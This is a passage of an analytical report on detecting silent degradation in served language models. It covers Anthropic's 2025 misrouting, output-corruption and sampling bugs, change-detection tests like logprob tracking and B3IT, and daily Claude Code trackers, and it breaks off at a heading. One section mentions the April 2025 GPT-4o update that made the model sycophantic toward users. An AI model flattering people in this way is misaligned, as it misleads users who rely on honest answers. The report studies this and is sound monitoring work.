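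About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This figure supports the idea that the errors came in clusters. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong type of server, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one error after 44 requests and a 98% chance after 500. A coding tool can easily send hundreds of requests in a few days, because it contacts the model again after each step. But many of the other 70% may have used Claude Code very little, so the figure doesn't show how strong the clustering was.

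Two careful testers could have reached opposite conclusions. If each account had a 30% chance of encountering the fault, a tester with one account would probably have found nothing, while ten such testers would have had a 97% chance that at least one of them encountered it. Even that tester might have seen only one bad answer. Anthropic described users' complaints as confusing and contradictory for the same reason, since the fault affected some users and not others.

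A fixed probe suite would almost certainly have missed the misrouting between 5 and 28 August. Existing benchmark questions could have exposed the fault, but any ordinary suite would have run them far too few times. From 29 August, a suite with about 2,000 runs a day from many accounts might have raised an alarm within a week. That alarm would have come no earlier than the spike in users' negative reports on 29 August, and at about the same time as the fix on 4 September. On Bedrock and Vertex AI, no realistic suite would have detected anything.

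### Output corruption

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

This was almost certainly the problem that Anthropic had announced at the end of August. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes the notice, which described malformed answers and trouble with tools in Claude Code. According to the notice, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. The same configuration affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

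The best probe for this fault is a character check. The suite asks questions in English that give no reason to use another script, and a program searches each answer for Thai, Chinese or other unexpected characters. Since the questions can be about anything, the program can also check answers the suite already collects for other purposes, so adding it takes almost no extra work.

An accuracy benchmark is a poor substitute for the character check because a stray word often leaves the final answer correct. A model can write a Thai greeting halfway through a calculation and still get the right result, and a scorer that checks only the final number will pass it. Suppose the fault corrupted one answer in 1,000. Even if every corrupted answer failed, the pass rate would fall only from 80% to 79.92%, and detecting that drop would take about 3.9 million runs per period. By the 3/r rule, the character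 check would need only 3,000 answers, if all the corrupted ones contained a stray character.

Anthropic did not publish the real rate. It wrote only that the error was occasional and that "a small subset" of users asking in English might have seen the Thai greeting. A suite that collected 1,000 English answers per day from each model would have had about 2,350 from Opus 4.1 before the rollback. That would have given it a 95% chance of catching the fault if at least one answer in 800 was corrupted. For Sonnet 4, it would have collected about 8,000 answers in eight days, enough for the same chance at a rate of one in 2,700.

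Longer answers would have improved these odds. If the fault could occur at any token, a 1,000-token answer was about ten times as likely to contain an error as a 100-token one. A tester looking for stray characters should therefore ask for essays or long explanations, even if short answers are easier to score for accuracy.

A single answer with characters from an unexpected script is evidence of a fault only if healthy servers almost never produce one. Correct answers to questions about translation, foreign names or text encoding may contain other scripts, so those questions don't belong in this part of the suite. A model may also occasionally mix languages when the servers have no fault. A baseline of several thousand answers would show whether this happens often enough to matter.

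The check also misses stray tokens in the Latin alphabet. To catch these, the suite can ask for short programs and run each one through a parser, which finds syntax errors without executing the code. A strong model rarely makes syntax errors in a short program, but the scorer has to exclude answers cut off by the length limit. An unexpected but valid word, such as the wrong variable name, would pass the parser and might show up only when the program runs.

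A saved English explanation from 26 August with a Thai greeting in the middle would have been unusually good evidence of a fault. It would have been much harder to dismiss than an impression that the model had become less intelligent, and Willison remarked that complaints about worse models often turn out to be unfounded. The tester could also have sent the same prompts through Bedrock or Vertex AI, which did not have this fault. Thousands of clean answers there would have pointed to Anthropic's own servers as the cause.

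A designer could have foreseen the character check, since answers to English questions should be in English. Gibberish is also a familiar symptom of faulty serving software. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied public bug reports from vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models. Among the silent errors in those reports, nonsense, endless repetition and gibberish made up one of the three main types of symptom. After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, where they can stop a faulty configuration before customers see it.

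A suite with a character check would probably have caught the corruption if it affected at least one answer in 1,000. At that rate, a suite collecting 1,000 answers a day would have had a 63% chance of seeing a corrupted answer within the first day and a 90% chance before the rollback of Opus 4.1. The public notice came after that rollback, at 17:02 UTC on 29 August, according to IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of the notice on a site that tracks outages. The notice did not mention Sonnet 4, so a suite that also probed that model could have shown that the problem continued after the Opus rollback. For Sonnet 4, the alarm could have come almost a week before the rollback. If the fault affected only one answer in 100,000, a suite of this size would probably have missed it.

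### The token that disappeared

The top-k fault was in the sampling code, which picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's code uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit, typically 99% or 99.9%, and ignores the rest.

Claude's models are too large for one chip, so the token probabilities are spread across several, which must coordinate to find the most likely tokens. Anthropic used approximate top-k, a fast method that may make mistakes about the least likely candidates but should always keep the most likely one. In August 2025, it sometimes dropped the most likely token too.

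Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of France is". It gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, "the" 1%, and other tokens the remaining 2%. If "Paris" disappears from the list, the code chooses from the remaining tokens, and the chance of "the" rises from 1% to about a third. The model calculated the probabilities correctly, but the answer continues with a token that it gave a very low probability.

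In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had discovered a related problem in which the TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Two parts of the code could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it on 26 August 2025 when it deployed a rewrite that it believed had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug that could make approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

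A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together. Its size depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also depended on two other things that an outside tester doesn't control: which operations ran before and after it, and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

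Some variation between batches is normal. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order often depends on the batch size. The paper cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most likely token. It is difficult for a probe to distinguish this harmless noise from a token that has disappeared.

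*MarginGate* (2026) measured the noise in five open models by comparing answers generated at various batch sizes with a fixed reference answer. It counted only the first difference in each comparison, because after that the model is continuing a different text. Depending on the model and the task, varying the batch size changed between 0.32% and 1.27% of tokens. If a probe only counted how often the answer to a maths problem changed, this noise could easily hide a rare sampling fault.

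A probe with one nearly certain next token would avoid most of it. Tiny rounding differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, but they shouldn't change which token is chosen when one has a probability of 99.9%. Top-p sampling makes the healthy result even more predictable, because if one token's probability is above the limit, the code should discard the others and pick that token every time.

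A copying task easily produces many such tokens in one answer. A suite could ask the model to reproduce a list of 300 random words exactly, and a program could compare the copy with the original. After the first few words, almost every token is nearly certain. If the code drops one, the model may continue correctly with the next word, but the comparison will still reveal the mistake. An ordinary benchmark would often miss the mistake for the same reason that it misses a stray Thai word.

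With 200 copies of 500 tokens each, the suite would check 100,000 tokens per day. If the fault affected one token in 50,000, independently of the others, a day's copies would contain two errors on average, with about an 86% chance of at least one. But the errors were probably not independent, because tokens in the same answer are processed in similar batches, and runs sent in quick succession are processed under similar traffic. Spreading the 200 copies over the day, about one every seven minutes, would sample more batch sizes than sending them all at 3 a.m.

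The suite would also have needed to include the right model, because one that tested only the models most people were using might have found nothing. Anthropic confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model. It later rolled back the change on Opus 3 because users had described problems consistent with the fault. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 even after a long investigation, but they rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

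A designer could have included a copying task without hindsight, as a basic check that a model can repeat what it has just read. Running it hundreds of times a day would have been harder to justify, because a task that never fails looks like a waste of money. Anthropic's engineers had a better reason to run it that often, since they had already seen the most likely token disappear in December 2024.

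Anthropic could also have tested the sampling code directly, without a language model. The test would give the code a known set of probabilities at many batch sizes and check that it always kept the highest one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", meaning automatic tests of small pieces of code. He noted that the test published for the compiler bug only printed its results. His criticism is reasonable, but a unit test might have missed the bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations. Anthropic eventually wrote a short program that reproduced it, so an isolated test was at least possible.

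Repeated copying through Anthropic's API would plausibly have revealed the fault in Haiku 3.5 within a day or two of 26 August. That would have been about a week before the rollback and almost two weeks before *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status notice of 9 September, informed users of it. But Anthropic did not publish how often the token disappeared or which batch sizes were affected, so nobody can calculate the chance of detection. Probing probably would not have caught the fault in Sonnet 4, because engineers with full access to the servers found nothing.

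### Why Anthropic's own evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also test it by hand, and a small group of users or servers gets it first. None of these checks revealed the three bugs before users did.

One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the benchmarks still recorded a success. Another was that the evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied on them too heavily. In the example above, misrouting lowered the average score by only 0.16 points. More runs would have reduced the noise, but they would not have fixed a scorer that ignored stray characters.

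The evaluations may also not have run on the systems that served users. Anthropic said it planned to run them continuously on "true production systems", and gave the load-balancing error as an example of what this would catch. An evaluation that sends its prompts directly to a chosen test server bypasses the router, so it cannot detect a routing fault however many prompts it sends. If Anthropic's evaluations worked this way, they failed the first condition, even though Anthropic owned all the servers.

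User complaints did not make up for these gaps. The reports in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback. Later, the bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

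Other serving software has produced a similar mix of symptoms. Of the 70 resolved silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied, 43.8% appeared mainly as lower scores on standard benchmarks. The others produced gibberish, inconsistent answers or broken formatting, which accuracy scores are less suited to detecting. The percentages are only a rough guide because the researchers searched for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", and the sample excludes errors that nobody noticed.

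An existing benchmark could easily have detected some of these errors. In one case, a bug in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by nearly 30%. Developers still spent months looking for the cause. The misrouting at Anthropic was harder to detect because most requests were unaffected.

A provider can also compare its servers with a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues give both the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices during sampling. Over 98% of tokens then match exactly, and larger differences suggest a fault. This method identified simulated bugs and sampling errors in open models. It requires the model's weights, so Anthropic could have used it in August 2025 but its customers could not. Karvonen and colleagues cite the Claude incident as a reason for such checks, but they attribute the stray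 characters to the bug that dropped the most likely token. Anthropic describes these as two separate bugs.

### Whether the promised evaluations are running

Anthropic promised to run evaluations on production systems and to use more sensitive ones that could reliably tell a working version from a broken one. It has not published how the resulting monitoring works, how many runs it uses or what size of fault it can detect.

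Anthropic's later guide for developers recommends turning tests with high pass rates into a regression suite that runs continuously "to catch any drift". That matches the plan from September 2025, but the guide is advice to others and doesn't report on Anthropic's own servers.

Stronger evidence comes from April 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* stated that the company could "immediately confirm" that a new set of faults had not affected its API or the software that runs its models. In August 2025 Anthropic had needed weeks to locate the problem, so it had probably gained some way of checking production quickly, but it did not describe the check. Its evaluations initially failed to reproduce the new faults, which were in the Claude Code harness.

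Palcuie's talk gives a narrower view of how Anthropic's reliability engineers notice incidents. His examples start from error messages, crashes and traffic graphs, which would not have revealed any of the 2025 bugs because the faulty servers still returned answers. But the talk was about using Claude during incidents, so he may have had no reason to mention quality evaluations.

The clearest evidence that Anthropic now has a dedicated system for this kind of fault is a job advert, *Performance Engineer, Inference Systems* (2026), which the company first posted in May 2026 and updated in August. It describes a team that owns a "correctness evaluation pipeline" covering different chips, number formats and server configurations, and that investigates the regressions it finds. The advert also shows that, a year after the three bugs, Anthropic was still hiring people to solve the problem that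 had hidden them. One of its sample projects is to redesign the test that a release must pass, by working out which signals reliably separate real regressions from noise.

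## 2024 to 2026: tests that detect any change in a model's outputs

When a provider replaces or reconfigures a model, the frequency of each possible answer almost always changes, even if the answers get no worse. From 2024 on, researchers published several tests that measure only such shifts. This approach, called change detection, needs neither correct answers nor a judge. It also largely avoids the problem of hindsight, because a designer doesn't have to guess which ability will suffer. However, an alarm doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

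### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of answers to the same prompts, such as an API's answers today and its answers a month ago. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. From these counts they calculate a distance between the samples called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between answers from different samples.

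Suppose two answers from the same sample share 6 of their 50 tokens on average, but answers from different samples share only 5. The discrepancy is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. If the model hadn't changed, the discrepancy would be close to zero. The tester can use a permutation test to check whether chance could produce a 2. This means pooling all the answers, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two new groups and recalculating the discrepancy. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 2 or more, the tester concludes that the model's outputs have changed.

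An ordinary probe suite is a special case of this method that scores each answer only as pass or fail and compares pass rates. Gao and colleagues point out that such a coarse measure can miss a change.

In the main experiment, open models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia text ten times each. With these 250 short answers, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets software recognise the text later.) The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also had more than 50% power to detect 42 steps of extra training on code in one of Meta's small Llama models, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. Training on one subject changes answers on others, so a change test doesn't need to target the fault.

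In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) and found that 11 differed from the Llama weights that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. But a larger discrepancy in outputs did not reliably mean worse answers. On coding problems, the discrepancy between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. In one comparison, one version wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense, so their outputs differed greatly although they were about equally inaccurate.

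In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduce each text to a single number, such as its word count or how positive its wording is. They then apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For instance, if 40% of the old texts but 55% of the new ones have fewer than 150 words, the gap at 150 words is 15 percentage points.

Dima and colleagues used five older OpenAI models to write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They also mixed texts from two of the models in various proportions, which resembles a fault that affects only some requests. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count distinguished mixtures three percentage points apart in 97% of comparisons, but never mixtures two points apart. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished mixtures two points apart in 84% of comparisons, but never mixtures one point apart.

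Another experiment added an instruction to a Llama model's system prompt to ignore the statement that it was the darkest and saddest language model ever. The average positivity of its book reviews fell from 0.584 to 0.420 on a scale from −1 to 1. A similar instruction about the brightest and happiest model ever also lowered the average, to 0.480. The test detected both changes, but nobody could have worked out from the lower scores which instruction had been added.

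### Logprob tracking

A sampled answer shows only which token the model picked. Some APIs also return logprobs, which show how likely the alternatives were. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send a model the letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the logprobs of the most likely candidates for that token.

Identical requests don't return identical logprobs. When the researchers repeatedly sent "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. One reason is the rounding noise from changing batch sizes, and another is that successive requests may go to different chips. A tester therefore can't raise an alarm whenever two readings differ, and has to compare averages over several requests:

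S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appear in either sample, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average logprobs of token i in the first and second samples. If a response doesn't list a token, the token gets the lowest logprob in that response. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so S is 0.2. A permutation test then shows how often chance alone would produce a value this large.

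The method works only where the API returns logprobs. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 variants of a model. Some variants were trained further on 1 to 512 conversations, some had a fraction of their weights removed, and others had random noise added to their weights. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants.

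They compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The test statistic for the exam was the average absolute change in accuracy per question.

| | Logprob tracking | 100 MMLU questions | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.670 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.864 to 0.958 | 0.802 to 0.944 | 0.612 to 0.731 |
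| Yearly cost of hourly sampling | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. It is 0.5 for a test that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect test.

The exam did surprisingly well, and its confidence interval overlaps widely with that of logprob tracking. This is probably because the researchers compared each question separately, so opposite changes could not cancel out as they can in a suite of primes and composites. Anyone who already runs a probe suite can calculate this statistic from the existing scores.

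Logprob tracking is far cheaper and more sensitive to the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the exam needed one in 16 to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. It could also detect a single training step on one conversation. Few users would notice such a change, so a test this sensitive will mostly find changes that don't matter to them.

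The $0.14 in the table pays for one request an hour for a year, given the paper's token counts and prices. A test in the benchmark compares ten requests with ten others, so collecting a new sample at that rate takes ten hours. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, and the other two methods would also cost ten times as much as the table shows.

### The field study

In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, each time comparing the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens have changed by a factor of roughly 2.7, so they made the test much less sensitive than in the benchmark to reduce false alarms.

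They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were on models with published weights. Microsoft Azure had two suspected changes, one of them on GPT-4o.

None of the 37 changes was on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which the researchers observed for a combined 6.9 years. By the 3/r rule, OpenAI's true rate could be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. There could also have been any number of changes that were too small for the detection rule to flag or too gradual to stand out from its rolling baseline.

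Nobody confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. A superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text probably caused one alarm, on an endpoint run by Chutes, because the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, which reports on a separate monitoring project, describes one alarm whose cause the provider confirmed. The alarm occurred in December 2025 at Parasail, which said it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. In November, the project recorded a change at nearly every check of one model at DeepInfra. With alarms that frequent, a customer could not practically have investigated each one as a possible degradation.

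### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by a larger group that again includes Chauvin, introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for APIs that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely first token of the answer.

Such prompts are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model at low temperatures. A model gives each candidate token a raw score, and lowering the temperature makes it favor the highest-scoring token more strongly. Suppose tokens A and B have equal scores, so the model picks each half the time. If a small change to the model raises A's score by 0.01, the model picks A 50.25% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 99.995% of the time at a temperature of 0.001. If A had already been ahead by a full point, the model would have picked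 A every time at the lower temperature, both before and after the change.

The paper's phase-transition theorem generalises this example. It describes how temperature affects the ratio between the effect of a small change in the weights and the noise from random sampling. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token has the highest score. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, the ratio grows without limit for almost all changes, except those that leave the tied tokens' scores equal.

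Exact ties should be rare in theory, but rounding of the scores and noise between identical requests make them common in practice. To find them, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so the tester has to search again after each major change.

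The basic test raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two samples, old or new. This is too strict for small samples because, with two equally likely tokens, three new answers have a 25% chance of all being the same even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore measured how far the token frequencies had shifted in their experiments and averaged this over five prompts.

On a new version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At that price, Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61, even at temperature zero, and reaching 0.88 cost $67. These results aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because the models and variants were different. The costs aren't comparable either, because $2.20 pays for a complete test of 15 requests every hour.

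The researchers then monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the frequencies had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. Eight endpoints changed by this rule. In one case, the provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two other changes might be related to another entry in the same changelog, although they occurred at other providers.

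### What the tests would have shown about GPT-4 and GPT-4o

None of these methods existed in December 2023, when OpenAI said that it had not updated GPT-4 since 11 November. Comparing text samples would still have been a good way to check the claim, because a change test covers any kind of update. Copying 250 answers from ChatGPT by hand, at two minutes each, would have taken about eight hours. But a difference would not have proved OpenAI wrong, because the app's system prompt may have contained the current date, and a sensitive test might have detected the date's effect on the answers.

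A finding of no difference would also have been only limited evidence that a model was unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing to check unofficial resellers of commercial models. It warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested and does not certify that the provider is serving the right model.

Model Equality Testing was already available when the sycophantic GPT-4o update came out in April 2025. If someone had run it in the ChatGPT app, it would probably have detected the new version, but the update was public, so an alarm would have added little. A change test can't distinguish flattery from better advice, and a good one would have raised the same alarm for each of the five major updates to GPT-4o.

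The cheaper methods would not have worked in the app, which provides neither logprobs nor a temperature setting. They would probably have detected no change in the API, because the update apparently never reached it.

Dima and colleagues' approach would have been somewhat more informative, because it shows which feature of the text has changed. A sudden rise in positive wording would have given testers a reason to look for flattery, but it could also have meant that the model had become friendlier without becoming less honest. Testers would still have needed the probes for unwarranted praise, and those probes would have detected the problem on their own.

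### What the tests would have shown about the Claude bugs

The field study was running during Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs of August and September 2025, but Anthropic was not among its ten providers. The paper also does not mention Claude among the models that return logprobs, so outsiders probably could not have tracked Claude's logprobs, although Anthropic could have done so internally.

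Even with logprobs, a test of averages would have been a poor way to detect the misrouting. Suppose the wrong servers shifted each token's logprob by 1.0. The average would have moved by 0.008 with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 0.16 at the peak of 16%. Both are far below the field study's threshold of 1.0. The peak also lasted only an hour, while the study averaged over 24 hours.

Checking each request separately would have worked much better. If the logprobs from a wrong server had been clearly outside the normal range, a single misrouted request would have revealed the fault. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the 3/r rule gives about 375 requests to catch one, compared with roughly 980,000 benchmark questions in the earlier calculation. At one request an hour, the tester would probably have caught one by about 20 August, nine days before complaints spiked. At one a minute, it would have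 taken just over six hours. At the GPT-4.1 prices used in the paper, 375 requests cost less than a cent.

This estimate relies on favourable assumptions. Anthropic did not say how the wrong servers differed, and a one-letter prompt might have produced the same logprobs on all of them. Routing was sticky, so the tester might have needed to send requests from many accounts. The tester would also have needed a long baseline without such outliers.

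B3IT would have had more trouble with a change that affected only a small share of requests. When a model changes, its border inputs typically go from two answers to one. If that happens on 0.8% of requests, the overall frequencies of the two answers shift from 50% each to 50.4% and 49.6%. Detecting that shift would take a huge sample. An unfamiliar third token would be much easier to spot. If the wrong servers had produced one in half their answers, it would probably have appeared at least once in 750 requests. But the method's usual reference sample of 50 answers per prompt is too small to establish that a token is new.

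Tests for dishonest resellers face the same dilution, because a reseller can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) tested for substitution with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. To be caught 95% of the time, a reseller using a substitute of a similar class had to swap between 34% and 75% of requests with one round of questions, or between 22% and 55% with two. Claude's misrouting always stayed below 22% of requests, and it probably changed the answers less than a different model would.

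*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. It relies on the observation that a provider's ordinary settings shift the whole batch of answers, while partial substitution adds a few unusual ones. The company reports that the method detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives ln(1/δ)/(εq) as the number of requests such a search needs. Here ε is the share of requests that are swapped, q is the chance that a swapped answer is detectably different, and δ is the accepted risk of missing the swap. With a 5% risk, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the formula matches the 3/r rule. In a test with a small model stored at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision, q was 0.42 on the best probe, and 72 requests were enough when 10% of requests were swapped.

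The formula gives about 890 requests at Claude's share of 0.8%. But the paper mentions a false-positive rate of about 5%. If that rate applies to single answers, 890 requests would produce about 45 false signs of a swap and only three true ones.

The output corruption had a much more reliable sign, the Thai or Chinese characters in English text. A one-token test would still have been a bad way to look for them, because one request an hour yields only 24 tokens a day, while 1,000 essays of 500 tokens each contain half a million. Comparing whole answers token by token doesn't help much either, because one stray word hardly affects the average similarity. The character check described earlier is simpler and more sensitive.

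The top-k fault made the sampling code drop the most likely token, so logprobs recorded before that step would have looked normal. Border inputs would also tend to hide the fault, because if the code drops A, the answer becomes B, which the healthy model gives half the time anyway. The copying task would have been a better probe. A test that runs only at temperature zero could also miss the fault. The B3IT researchers noticed that many endpoints behave differently at exactly zero than just above it, and suspect that providers use special code for that setting.

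### Using a change test as a trigger

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running logprob tracking frequently and investigating more thoroughly whenever it raises an alarm. This makes sense because logprob tracking is cheap but can't measure quality, and a full probe suite, which can, is expensive.

Running a probe suite only after an alarm could cost far less than running it every day. In the earlier example, 1,090 short questions to GPT-6 Sol cost about $7, so asking them daily would cost about $2,400 a year. At the field study's average of 0.86 alarms per endpoint per year, asking them only after an alarm would cost about $6 a year, plus $7 for the baseline. For 1,090 long coding tasks, the yearly cost would fall from about $160,000 to about $800, including one baseline. These are rough estimates because they combine GPT-6 Sol's prices with an alarm rate measured on other models.

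The trigger also reduces false alarms from repeated testing. A suite run daily with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. If the suite ran only when the trigger fired, 0.86 times a year, it would wrongly report a change in quality about once in 23 years. Harmless updates would still set off the trigger, but the suite could then show that the scores had not changed.

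The suite still needs a baseline from before the change, so the tester should run it in full when monitoring starts and after each confirmed change. While the trigger detects no change, the tester has less reason to repeat the baseline, although a small or partial change could still have gone undetected and made it out of date.

The biggest risk is a fault that doesn't set off the trigger, because then the suite never runs. A trigger based on averages would have missed the Claude misrouting, so even excellent quality probes would not have helped. The B3IT study's rule would also miss short-lived faults, because it requires a change to last at least four days. Opus 4.1's output corruption lasted only 56.5 hours. Requiring a shorter duration would catch such faults but cause more false alarms.

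A test that runs only on the API would also miss faults in a product's harness, such as the Claude Code faults of 2026. The lack of an alarm would still have been helpful, because it would have suggested looking for the cause in the product instead of the model. Testing through the product could detect such faults, but any routine software update might also set off an alarm.

Some newer models also rule out the cheapest triggers. GPT-6 Astra offers neither logprobs nor custom temperatures, so a tester has to compare text samples. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that this can still be inexpensive. They ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option against a stored reference sample. In tests on 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, five such prompts and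 250 requests usually revealed when one model had completely replaced another. In a cost analysis of four models, an audit cost at most five cents, not counting the reference sample. Changed settings sometimes set off the test when the model was the same. Miao and colleagues also note that replacing only some of the answers is harder to detect.

A sensible compromise is to run a cheap trigger every hour, and to run the full suite about once a month as well as whenever the trigger detects a change. The trigger would shorten the delay in detecting faults that affect every request, and the monthly runs could find lasting faults that the trigger missed. Daily checks for stray characters and failed copying tasks could look for rare faults.

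## 2026: daily public trackers and the Claude Code degradations

In 2026, several outsiders ran fixed probe suites every day through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic has since acknowledged four changes that made Claude Code worse that year, one in January and three in March and April. The method can therefore be tested more directly here than in the earlier episodes, although few of the trackers' results from those months remain on record.

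### Marginlab's tracker

Marginlab's tracker runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a coding benchmark by Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Each task requires the model to change an existing software project, and automatic tests check whether the change works.

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 prompted the project. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying it has no ties to the model providers and always uses the latest release of Claude Code with the newest model. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* adds that Marginlab runs Claude Code directly, without a harness of its own. The tracker also records tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls (steps in which the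 model reads a file, edits one or runs a command).

Testing the product itself was the right choice for 2026, because all four changes were in Claude Code's harness. A tracker like the one described in LLM Weather's *About & Methodology*, which sends the same prompts to providers' APIs every four hours, could not have detected these changes. But when Marginlab's score moves, it's hard to tell whether the model or the harness has changed.

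For each period, Marginlab publishes the smallest change in the pass rate that it counts as statistically significant. A true fall of exactly that size would raise an alarm only half the time, because the measured score is equally likely to land above or below the true one. The last column therefore gives the fall that would raise an alarm four times out of five.

| Period | Runs | Published threshold | Fall detected 80% of the time |
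|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 points | 19.7 points |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

The daily threshold matches the simple formula for 50 runs if the baseline is exact and between about 52% and 56%. The other two thresholds are slightly lower than the 5.2 and 2.6 points the same formula gives.

Running 50 tasks a day at API prices would have cost about $100 to $150 a day, so Marginlab used a $200-a-month subscription. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a co-creator of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. This would detect a fall of about three points within a day, but at $2 to $3 per task it would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

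Subscriptions are cheaper but have usage limits, which can spoil the data. eval-claude's *Did They Nerf Claude?* describes another tracker, which gives Claude models 50 graduate-level science questions through Claude Code twice a day. Its maintainers removed 21 results because the subscription had reached its weekly limit or some answers had failed to complete. They removed six more that had used 200 questions instead of 50. If they had kept the runs with missing answers, the chart could have shown declines that had nothing to do with the model.

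### The January alarm

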